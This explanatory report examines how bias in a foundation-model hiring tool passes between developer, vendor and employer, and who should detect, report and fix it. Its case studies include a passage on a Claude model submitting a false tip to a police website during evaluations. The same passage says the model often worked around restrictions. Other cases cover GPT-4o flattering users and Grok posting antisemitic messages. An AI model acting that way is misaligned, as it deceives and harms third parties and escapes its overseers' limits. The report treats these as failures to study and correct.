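These numbers are for fixed A and B, but A depends on the developer's weights and B depends on the direction of the new weights. The health company might therefore reduce the conflict by choosing its weights well. The theorem shows why a conflict can arise but does not determine how serious it will be.

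To see the effect in practice, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, all with the standard ResNet18 design, to tell water birds from land birds in the Waterbirds image collection. Water birds usually appear against water in these pictures, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. The background stood in for the protected characteristic.

The researchers added a penalty for unfairness to the classification error in both the original training and the fine-tuning, and varied its strength from 0 to 25.6. They tried three definitions of unfairness, based on gaps in selection rates, false positive rates, or both true and false positive rates. They then plotted the accuracy and fairness of the models that fine-tuning could produce from each original classifier.

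Stronger original constraints worsened the available combinations of accuracy and fairness. Those combinations also depended more on the fairness definition chosen for the original classifier than on the one chosen during fine-tuning. A decision that a vendor had no part in and may not know about could thus limit its options.

Results from bird pictures may not apply to CVs, and the strongest penalties may be harsher than any developer would use. In the experiments by Arzaghi and colleagues, correcting the models first changed their later accuracy on employment and income by less than one percentage point. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues also caution against using their result to argue for leaving models uncorrected, since a developer that imposes no constraint is also making a choice that affects everyone downstream.

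### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

A correction can remain intact and still not make the product fair. Suppose the employer requires applicants to pass both the vendor's CV screen and another company's skills test. Each passes half of the men and half of the women, so each has an impact ratio of 1.00. The same men pass both, but among the women, passing one has no bearing on passing the other. Half of the men and only a quarter of the women therefore pass both, an impact ratio of 0.50.

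| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the CV screen | 50% | 50% |
| Pass the skills test | 50% | 50% |
| Pass the skills test, among those who passed the CV screen | 100% | 50% |
| Pass both | 50% | 25% |

The impact ratio for the whole process is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.50. Neither supplier would find this by testing its own product on all the applicants, because the difference comes from how the two results overlap. The employer could find it by comparing how men and women who passed the first stage fared in the second.

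Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that this is a general problem. They mostly define fairness as giving people who are similarly suited to something similar chances of getting it. In one of their examples, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for a single ad space on a web page.

Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. The household-goods advertiser always wins when it bids, and it bids for the first person 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second person is therefore twice as likely to see it, even though the job advertiser treated them identically.

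Repeated decisions can cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In a second group, half are certain of acceptance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, the chance of at least one acceptance rises to 1 − 0.25² = 93.75% in the first group. In the second group, it stays at 100% for one half and rises to 75% for the other, for an average of 87.5%.

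Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair system. Testing the components separately therefore can't establish whether the whole system is fair. Their remedy for competing advertisers leaves each advertiser's system unchanged. The platform picks an advertiser at random, without regard to who is viewing the page, and then lets that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. However, the platform shows fewer advertisements as a result.

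The overlap between the people who pass each component can also change after the employer has tested the whole process. Suppose half of each sex passed the CV screen and half passed the skills test, and the two results were unrelated, so 25% of each sex passed both. The developer then updates the language model. The CV screen still passes half of each sex, but the men it passes are now the same men who pass the skills test. Now 50% of men pass both, compared with 25% of women, so the ratio of women's to men's pass rates for the whole process falls from 1.00 to 0.50. The developer's and the vendor's own tests show no change.

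### When the developer releases a new version

Scoring a CV against a job description resembles judging whether a document answers a search query, a task on which researchers have tested model updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares older and newer versions of models from six families, with the rest of the system unchanged. In every family, the newer versions misjudged some items that the older ones had judged correctly, even where overall accuracy improved. How often this happened depended heavily on the prompt. Going back to the older version could turn more correct answers into wrong ones than the upgrade had.

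*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looks at programming tasks and finds no warning sign that works across models for predicting which results an update would spoil. Such a sign would let a vendor retest only the decisions it expected the update to affect.

An update can also break the software around a model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of several Claude models on programming tasks. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, one wrote in the wrong programming language, and others returned errors or empty results. A change like this could disable a vendor's safeguard, such as scoring each CV twice with the applicant's sex switched the second time, because the safeguard works only if the model returns both scores in a format the vendor's software can read.

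A model may change without getting a new version number. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed one. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the host, but models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one failure is weak evidence of a change.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic case. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name and measured how strongly its evaluations shaped the preferences of AI agents. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. They checked that their procedure and the model's name had not changed, and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation.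 However, the zeros could also mean that some other part of the system had stopped working.

A vendor can check for changes by keeping a fixed set of test cases and running them through each new version. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much the outcomes change:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes, such as "shortlist" or "reject", that the old and new versions give for the same case x. D is the probability that these outcomes differ, and the vendor estimates it as the share of test cases whose outcome changes.

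In the hiring case, the vendor's two fixes produced a shortlist of 300 men and 270 women, a ratio of 0.90. Suppose the vendor keeps those 2,000 applications as its test set, and the developer releases a new version. Fifteen men drop off the shortlist and 15 others join it, while 55 women drop off and 15 others join. In total 100 outcomes have changed, so

D = 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05

Only 5% of the outcomes changed, but the shortlist now has 300 men and 230 women, and the impact ratio has fallen to 0.77. If the same number of changes had been spread evenly between men and women, the ratio would hardly have moved. The vendor therefore needs to recalculate the impact ratio as well as D.

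D also misses changes that don't alter the outcome. If the cut-off is 60 and a woman's score falls from 90 to 61, she stays on the shortlist, but an employer that reads the highest-scoring CVs first may never reach hers. *RADE* recommends also scoring the content of the answers and adding new test cases that differ from the old ones.

A new version of the model may also use the scale differently. If it gives everyone five more points, keeping the cut-off at 60 has the same effect on the impact ratio as lowering it to 55 would have had under the old version.

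A vendor that uses an API can put off these problems by staying on an old version for as long as the host offers it. Once the host retires that version, the vendor has to switch to another and repeat its tests, even if nothing was wrong with the old one. If the vendor fine-tuned the old version on the host's computers, it may have to repeat the fine-tuning too.

### Weights that nobody can recall

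Vendors that run their own copies of an open-weight model have the opposite problem. No update from the developer can undo the corrections they make to those copies, but if the developer discovers a bias and publishes a corrected model, the copies already downloaded keep the bias. The developer may not even know whom to warn, because some people may have passed their copies on.

Many of them will also have built something on the faulty version. A vendor that fine-tuned it would lose that fine-tuning by switching to the corrected model, because the changes are in the old weights. It would have to fine-tune the new model and test the result, which costs money and requires the original fine-tuning data.

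Liu and colleagues found that the weight changes they used to reduce bias in one model also reduced it in variants of that model. A developer might therefore be able to publish a correction as a set of weight changes, which vendors could add to their own fine-tuned versions. Each vendor would still have to hear about the correction, choose to apply it, and check that it worked.

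## What happens after a harm is found and reported?

A developer can correct only the biases it knows about. In the hiring case, an applicant's complaint has to get past the employer and then the vendor before it reaches the company that trained the model.

### A complaint from one applicant

Each of the 790 women and 700 men rejected knows only that the employer turned them down. If 2% of each group complain, the employer gets about 16 letters from women and 14 from men, which is too even a split to suggest an impact ratio of 0.70. Most applicants of either sex miss the shortlist, so even when the product is badly biased, only 53% of those rejected are women. A complaint therefore helps mainly if it prompts the employer to count the men and women on its own shortlist.

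The applicant can't make the employer do that. Hopkins and colleagues draw on research that ranks an organisation's stakeholders by their power, legitimacy and urgency. Her claim is urgent, because somebody else will soon have the job, but she has little power over the employer and none over the vendor. Hopkins and colleagues add that large business customers can noticeably influence model suppliers. Her complaint will carry more weight if the employer takes it up as its own.

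The employer may have had no warning from its suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may not even know they created a risk. The employer's count could therefore be the first evidence of it.

### Passing it up the chain

Brown recommends contracts that let each company in the AI supply chain notify its supplier of a problem and ask for a remedy. In one of Brown's examples, which closely resembles the hiring case, a software firm fine-tunes a foundation model through an API and sells the result to employers as a recruitment service. The developer keeps the model's documentation up to date, and the software firm and the employers can retrieve it whenever a regulator asks for it.

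A developer can easily pass documents like these down the chain because it writes them once for everybody. A request for a fix has to go up the chain, from a smaller company to a larger one. Brown warns that downstream firms may be unable to negotiate their own contract terms, as already happens with cloud services. A vendor on a developer's standard terms can report the bias to the support desk, but may have no right to a correction or even an answer.

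Brown also describes a proposal from Stanford researchers for users to report failures and biases to the developer publicly, as programmers do with software bugs. Under the proposal, the developer would also tell everyone downstream when it changed or retired a model. Public reports would help other vendors that use the same model, since they otherwise have no particular reason to test for this bias. The reports could also embarrass the vendor that files them, because its customers would read them too.

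Brown cautions that making information available doesn't mean anyone will act on it; whoever receives it has to see the problem as theirs. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI, from data labellers to builders of finished products, and asked which ethical issues they thought they had the ability and responsibility to address. In a passage Brown quotes, Widder and Nafus report that interviewees consistently acknowledged harms but saw them as "another person's job to address", nearly always someone outside their own team.

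Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, traces this lack of responsibility to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it leaves nobody with enough knowledge to judge the whole system, so nobody feels responsible for it. Pressure to grow quickly makes the problem worse, as does treating ethical work as less important than the "real work" of building systems.

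Interviews with 27 people can illustrate this reasoning but can't show how common it is, and people may behave differently when they receive an actual complaint. Some participants also saw room to act through their firm's concern for its customers, through friendships, or through quiet resistance at work. A complaint from a valued customer or a friend at the vendor might get attention when a form would not, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to have either connection. Widder and Nafus suggest, among other remedies, stating more clearly which firm handles which ethical task, so that an engineer who opens a complaint at least knows who is responsible for it.

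### Reporting a flaw to the developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose models need standard report forms, legal protection and a body to pass their reports on. *FLARE-AI* (2026), by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It concludes that flaw reporting for AI does not currently work and is decades behind the equivalent for ordinary software.

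Many of the AI researchers interviewed for the study did not know that the reporting channels existed. Those who find one must work out whether it covers their problem. The study includes four forms run by developers, one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI. Three accept reports of vulnerabilities, a term that mostly refers to security weaknesses, and the fourth accepts reports of safety incidents. A gap between men's and women's scores that shows up only across 2,000 CVs doesn't clearly fit either category.

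The forms also range from seven questions to 53. Long forms discourage people from reporting, while short ones leave out details the recipient needs. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through a website, an API or another company's product) and where the person was, since laws differ by location. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box.

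Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. When the screening vendor swapped in another company's model, the ratio rose only to 0.88. That company might want to run the same test, but the vendor would have to find and fill in a second form to tell it about the problem.

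To deal with this, Longpre and colleagues built a tool that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar idea, a coordination centre whose members subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, could receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3". A vendor that had fine-tuned its own copy could presumably subscribe to the same label. This would help with open-weight models, whose developers often don't know who has a copy.

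It is too early to say whether any of this leads to more repairs. Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions with security researchers, but leave the effect on reporting rates and speed to future work. They also defer work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared data or dependence on an API, the kind at issue in the hiring case. Some laws are beginning to require incident reports, which may give developers more reason to agree on a form.

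### Repairs that became public

The best-documented repair of a bias began with an outside audit. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. These were single-purpose products, not foundation models, but their customers likewise used them through an API and could not retrain them. The test set had 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

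By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. That month, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
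| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first audit did better than the two that weren't, Kairos and Amazon. That fits the idea that public pressure drove the repairs, but nobody had measured Kairos or Amazon earlier, so they may have been improving too. It also matters who does the retest. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and measured a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the outside researchers found. The follow-up used the same photographs as the first audit, so it can't show how well the new versions handled other faces.

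Companies can act much faster when they run the product themselves and still have the old version. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users soon complained that the model had become absurdly flattering and would endorse even delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

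Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of flattery, which could affect both the training and the user trial meant to check it. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but even that many users' ratings don't help if they favour flattery. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. Its account gives no scores from before and after the repair.

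xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made its repair in the instructions. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X, where anyone could see them. xAI switched off the bot's replies that day. It later explained that a software change had added old instructions to the prompt for about 16 hours, among them to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The underlying model had not changed. xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and observing the effect, much as the vendor did in the hiring case, and then deleted them.

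Removing the original instructions did not remove the material that the bot's posts had already generated. Within days, people noticed that a new model, Grok 4, would search the web when asked for its surname, find jokes about the incident, and answer "MechaHitler". xAI had to edit the prompt again.

A false tip to the police in Philadelphia was much harder to notice than the harms in those two cases, which were plain to anyone who read a reply. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on a police website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them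 on 7 October, 81 days later.

The spam filter limited the harm but also hid it. An officer who read the message could hardly have known that it came from a language model, so only Anthropic could discover the cause. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world effect. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat in those tests whatever the model tends to do. Anthropic was also changing its training because, in most of the cases it reported, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and customers who give the model web access could encounter the same behaviour.

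Unlike these companies, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, depended on a supplier for the repair. A company named Cass ran the charity's chatbot, Tessa. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, wrote in a post that Tessa had advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. A NEDA official at first publicly dismissed her account. Maxwell then sent screenshots, and the charity took Tessa offline about a day after her post.

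The researchers who designed Tessa gave it pre-written answers. Cass later added generative AI in an upgrade that it said its contract covered. The charity NEDA said nobody had consulted it about the upgrade. NEDA could ask Cass to undo the change, but on its own it could only withdraw the chatbot. It did so just as it was closing its telephone helpline, so people looking for help lost both services.

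| Case | Who found the harm | Who could correct it | What changed | Time | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis, 2018 | Outside researchers | The developers | The models | Months | By outsiders, on the same photographs |
| Tessa, 2023 | A user | Cass | NEDA withdrew the product | About a day | None needed while it stayed offline |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users and OpenAI | OpenAI | System prompt, then a return to the old model | Two days for the prompt, about four for the model | No scores in OpenAI's account |
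| Grok, 2025 | Users of X | xAI | The bot's instructions | About 16 hours to switch off, then days | Internal experiments |
| False tip, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Web access during tests, then training | About 12 weeks | Training changes still under way in October 2026 |

The quick responses all involved switching something off, editing a prompt or going back to a saved version. Only the face-analysis companies had to build a better model than any they already had, and that took months. A biased hiring model may also need to be replaced with a new one, because an older version could easily have the same bias.

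These cases can't show how often reports lead to repairs. They are known because journalists covered them, researchers published them or the company disclosed them, while a complaint that goes no further than a support desk leaves no public record. They also over-represent large companies and embarrassing failures. OpenAI and xAI each trained the model, ran it and owned the product, so complaints didn't have to pass from one company to another. A single screenshot was also enough to prove what Tessa or Grok had said, but it could not show an impact ratio.

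### What a usable report contains

The developer in the hiring case needs enough detail to reproduce the bias without the vendor's product and preferably without anyone's real CV. The vendor can get most of that detail from the tests in which it replaced one component at a time.

| Part of the report | In the hiring case |
|---|---|
| Version | The model's exact version, the dates of the tests, the host, and whether the vendor used an API or its own copy |
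| Prompts | The vendor's full instructions, anything the employer added, the retrieved CVs, and any setting that makes answers vary from run to run |
| Inputs | Invented pairs of CVs that reproduce the problem, since real ones contain personal data |
| Group results | 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women shortlisted, and 234 women after the vendor removed its scoring advice |
| Repeatable test | A procedure that the developer can run on this version and the next, with the result that would count as a pass |

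The report should include the counts as well as the ratio, since a ratio from only 20 people would mean little. The figure of 234 is the most useful to the developer because it shows that the gap persists even when the request is only for a score, so the vendor's advice can't fully explain it.

For the repeatable test, the vendor might write 400 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and ask the model to score each CV. Suppose the woman's CV scores lower in 120 pairs, higher in 40, and the same in 240. If sex made no difference, the 160 unequal pairs would split roughly 80 to 80, and chance would rarely move either count by more than about 13. A split of 120 to 40 is far outside that range. If the developer's next version scores the woman's CV lower in 50 pairs and higher in 46, the difference is well within chance. The vendor should also report the average gap in points, since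 a model with those counts could still deduct ten points from each of the 50 women and only one from each of the 46 men.

A developer that receives all 400 pairs could train on them, and its model would then pass a retest on those pairs without treating other CVs any better. The vendor can guard against this by sending 200 and keeping the rest for its own retest. It should also rerun the original 2,000 applications through the corrected model. If the model treats the paired CVs equally but the shortlist is still unbalanced, the vendor should next check its own prompt, the retrieved CVs, and details such as career breaks, which were the same in both CVs of every pair.

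## Who should bear the duty to fix harms?

Suppose the vendor in the hiring case sends the developer a complete report of the bias. The developer could train a better model but knows little about the job, while the employer knows the job but can't change the model. Nearly everyone would agree that somebody should correct the bias, but people disagree about who should do it.

A duty to fix a harm is a duty to look for it, correct it and try to stop it happening again, which is different from a duty to pay for it. A party can have this duty without being to blame, just as a landlord may have to repair a boiler that a previous owner installed badly.

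### Duties on developers

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that developers should bear more of the duty. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful, less well resourced and badly placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee argues that responsibility for preventing harm should sit with "those who are best able to do so".

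*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of its report, says that UK laws apply to AI mainly at the point of deployment and that regulators have no power to test a system before release. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee much the same a year earlier, in a hearing published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that very few rules outside safety fields such as medicine cover developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI. Yet any business can now buy a tool that scans CVs, often built on a large language model.

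One reason to start with developers is that a flaw in a foundation model can recur wherever someone uses it. Suppose an applicant applies to five employers, and each employer's screening product wrongly rejects 30% of suitable people. If the products' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five wrongly reject her is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 400. If all five products rely on the same model and always agree, the chance is 30%. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they all fall on the same people, who have nowhere else to apply.

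*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* quotes a 2026 review for a UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which warns that changes in shared models can affect many firms at once. The effects may stay invisible within any one firm until they become "industry-wide patterns of harm".

Different models can also share a flaw. Törnberg found a bias against African American English in all 19 models tested. This suggests that an employer can't count on escaping a bias by changing supplier, and that one developer's correction would leave the same bias in its competitors' models. The result doesn't show how often two models would reject the same person, which would require comparing their decisions on each applicant.

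Others would place the duty on those who profit. In the 2025 hearing, Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws, a member of the committee, compared AI to a Ford car. She said the company's owners may know nothing about engineering, but people look for responsibility among those who profit. The comparison doesn't help much in the hiring case, because everyone profits. The developer and the vendor collect fees, and the employer saves its staff the work of reading 2,000 CVs. A car company also chooses its engines and sells the finished car, which makes it more like the vendor than the developer.

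The main objection to a duty on developers is that they don't know enough about how people will use their models. A developer can't tell whether a gap between men and women is justified in a job it knows nothing about. If it faces penalties for every possible use, it may make broad corrections that make its models worse for some uses, or refuse to supply products such as hiring tools.

The committee partly answers this by proposing that every organisation in the supply chain have a duty of due diligence, graded according to its role and the gravity of the risk. It also wants systems with a high risk of harming human rights to need approval before anyone supplies or uses them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee considers the EU's AI Act a possible "useful point of departure" for deciding who has which duties. On this view,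 the party "best able" to act can differ from task to task. In the hiring case, the developer is best able to retrain the model, while the employer is best able to notice the ratio of 0.70.

The government had two months to reply, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments. In November 2026 a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further on developers. Its *Guardrails for growth* calls for a strategy that may need five approaches, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

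### Duties on deployers

The government told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended this position at a hearing in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He argued that an organisation's legal responsibilities should be the same whether it uses AI or an older statistical method, and that governments regulate better when they can name the particular harm. He said developers have legal obligations too, but in most areas regulators check compliance after release. When Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval before release, he replied that AI is much more like the internet.

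The best argument for this position is that deployers know the context. The employer knows whether the job needs a licence or five years of unbroken practice, so it can judge whether a gap is justified. It also has the results for all 2,000 applicants, chose to automate the decision, and can stop using the product immediately. Without a duty to check the shortlist, it would have an incentive not to check.

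A duty on the employer also helps the applicant, who knows who turned her down but may never learn who made the software. She can complain to one organisation, which can then pursue its suppliers.

That last step often fails. An employer with a legal duty should in theory demand better products, and vendors should in turn demand better models, but a small employer has little bargaining power, which was the committee's original complaint. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that suppliers keep information confidential, and that a customer can ask only for information it knows it needs.

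A harder objection is that a deployer may be unable to judge the tool. Kevin Fong, an anaesthetist, told the committee in 2025 that the machines he uses to trace a patient's heartbeat have suggested diagnoses since he qualified in 1998. He accepts responsibility for reading the trace because his training covered how the machines work and where they fail. He can't question an AI system in that way, and he did not know how to apportion responsibility for relying on one.

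Fong's point is a strong objection to a duty to catch every bad recommendation. The hiring experiments described earlier support him, since reviewers mostly went along with moderately biased recommendations. His point is a much weaker objection to a duty to monitor results, because the employer can count the men and women on its shortlist without understanding language models.

### Duties that follow control

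Technology companies tend to prefer principles that don't assign responsibility to a particular party. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that "responsibility follows meaningful control". Asked about the Copilot assistant, which Microsoft builds partly on other companies' models, she said Microsoft has more control over its own models but puts the others through similar checks when it deploys them. Rob Sherman of Meta declined to say what the law should be. He expected a court to ask who was in the best position to guard against the harm, and to find in most cases that several parties were.

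Dividing duties by control would make the vendor responsible for its prompt and its choice of model, the developer for the model's training, and the employer for the cut-off and the decision to use the product. One argument for this division is that punishing a vendor for weights it can't edit will not change the weights.

But developers partly choose how much control they keep. A developer that publishes its weights gives up nearly all control over the copies. If its duty ended there, it could shed responsibility by releasing a model in the way that makes flaws hardest to correct, so the duty would have to cover the decision to release. Brown similarly suggests that policymakers consider how a developer releases a system when they allocate responsibility for its harms. A developer that keeps its model behind an API and forbids fine-tuning prevents its customers from repairing the model themselves,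 which is a good reason to expect more repairs from the developer.

Control is also of little use to a party that doesn't know about the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and five student researchers at Queen Mary University of London, argues that regulation assumes a responsible party knows about a risk and can control it, but that an AI supply chain may have no such party. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The table applies these four criteria to the hiring case.

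| | Developer | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A model that accounts for most of the measured gap | Scoring advice that widened the gap | Possibly the job description |
| Knowledge | How it trained the model | How the product turns text into scores | The job and the final results |
| Control | The weights | The prompt and the choice of model | The cut-off and whether to use the product |
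| Ability to prevent | Could test and correct the model before release | Could test the product before selling it | Could run a trial before rejecting anyone |

Every party has something in every row of the table, and the paper doesn't specify how to weigh one row against another. Under its proposal, the organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, because it governs the setting in which the AI acts. Suppliers would share responsibility for the risks they shaped. One way to involve them is to require that organisation to obtain promises from its suppliers. The FCA already requires this of financial firms that outsource their computing, and outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to the financial industry. An employer buying one screening product doesn't have an industry's bargaining power.

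Microsoft funded the research, but the views are the paper's own. The paper also covers banks, online platforms and other regulated firms that use AI agents, which can act without a person approving each step. Its argument about divided knowledge applies equally to hiring.

### Duties to disclose and evaluate

A law could require a fair result, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.80, or it could require certain steps, such as measuring the ratio and publishing it. Raman and colleagues favour the second kind of duty for general-purpose models. They argue that nobody can define a fair result for a model with thousands of uses, but that a law can specify what each organisation should find out and disclose.

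One proposal divides organisations into providers and deployers. Providers make a general-purpose model available to others, even if they only host models they did not train. They would research how their development decisions affect fairness later on and disclose whom they supply, or at least reveal enough for outside researchers to study those effects. Deployers build a model into a product or use it in their own operations, so a vendor that sells the product and an employer that uses it would both count. They would disclose information about their users and how the system adapts to them, and test the system for fairness at several levels.

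The levels matter because a test of the model alone can miss the harm. Speech recognition that makes more errors for some speakers is a problem in the model. If a court uses it to produce transcripts, the errors enter the official record and may influence a judgment, which is a problem in the wider system. Many such judgments may then widen inequality across society. Only the court can study how the errors affect its records and judgments, and perhaps only a researcher with information from many courts can study the effect on inequality.

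In the hiring case, such duties would have made the employer calculate the ratio before an applicant complained. If the developer had also disclosed its customers, a regulator could have warned other companies that screen CVs with the same model.

A duty to disclose is weak because a company can measure a bias and publish it without fixing it. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not guarantee accountability and may do harm if it exposes sensitive information. But they argue that having to disclose can itself change behaviour, and point to companies that altered or suspended systems after public audits. Those companies had reputations to protect, and a vendor that few applicants have heard of may feel less pressure.

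Their argument is also stronger for developers than for employers. A developer doesn't know which results to aim for, so a duty to investigate and disclose may be the most a law can sensibly demand across all uses. An employer is filling a particular job from a particular group of applicants. Once it has measured an unjustified gap, uncertainty about context no longer excuses it from acting.

### Companies that modify models

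A vendor that fine-tunes a model may undo the developer's correction, which makes it hard to hold the developer to a standard of safety or fairness. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what governments should do about such companies. Its definition covers anyone who alters another company's model by changing its weights or building software around it. This is a very large group. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, up from about 1,000 early that year.

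They consider three policies. In the first, a government would directly regulate the companies that modify models, so it could intervene when one of them makes a model more dangerous. But it would have to supervise thousands of companies, many of them small, and some would lack the access or information to find the risks they had created.

Alternatively, a government could require the original developers to guard against risky modifications. Developers could test how fine-tuning changes a model, monitor customers who fine-tune it through an API, or forbid certain changes. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it would do little for open-weight models, and developers might respond by banning useful changes. For example, a ban on altering a model's safeguards could stop the screening vendor from fine-tuning the model to remove a bias, because the host may be unable to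 tell a repair from a harmful change.

The mildest policy is to add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and on courts applying ordinary negligence law. Courts can deal with risks that no legislator foresaw, but only after someone has suffered harm and managed to prove the cause.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and adding duties on the original developers when governments regulate them. Modifiers would come later, if harms from modified models continued. Even then, the law would apply only to a modifier whose original model was already under regulation, and only in either of two situations:

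- It had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
- It had some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk, for example because the developer had warned against them or because they used a great deal of computing power.

Such a company would have to register with a regulator and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase.

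This scheme is a sensible way to find the few modifiers who might make a model useful for building weapons, the main kind of risk the paper addresses. It would probably miss the screening vendor, because fine-tuning on an employer's past decisions uses little computing power and could restore a bias without the vendor knowing. A warning from the developer would help, because the vendor could no longer claim it had no reason for concern. For ordinary bias, though, a rule based on how the model is used, such as a duty to test any product that ranks job applicants, would cover more of the relevant companies than a rule based on how they altered the model.

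Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm. They suggest this may be because the causal link is hard to prove. The case for regulating modifiers therefore rests more on experiments than on documented harms.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In the 1960s and 1970s, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to assign liability for accidents without first deciding who was at fault. He argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention, and should therefore place the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply.

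Suppose a biased model causes £20 million of harm a year across all the employers that use it. The developer can make a correction for £2 million that prevents 40% of the harm. The employers can check their own results for £10 million in total, which prevents 70%. The net gain from each is the harm it prevents minus its cost:

Developer: 0.40 × £20m − £2m = £6m

Employers: 0.70 × £20m − £10m = £4m

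If both act, and the employers' checks catch 70% of whatever the developer's correction misses, the remaining harm is 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%. Together they prevent 82%:

Both: 0.82 × £20m − £12m = £4.4m

The developer should act alone. But if the harm is £40 million, the order changes.

| Annual harm | Net gain, developer only | Net gain, employers only | Net gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|
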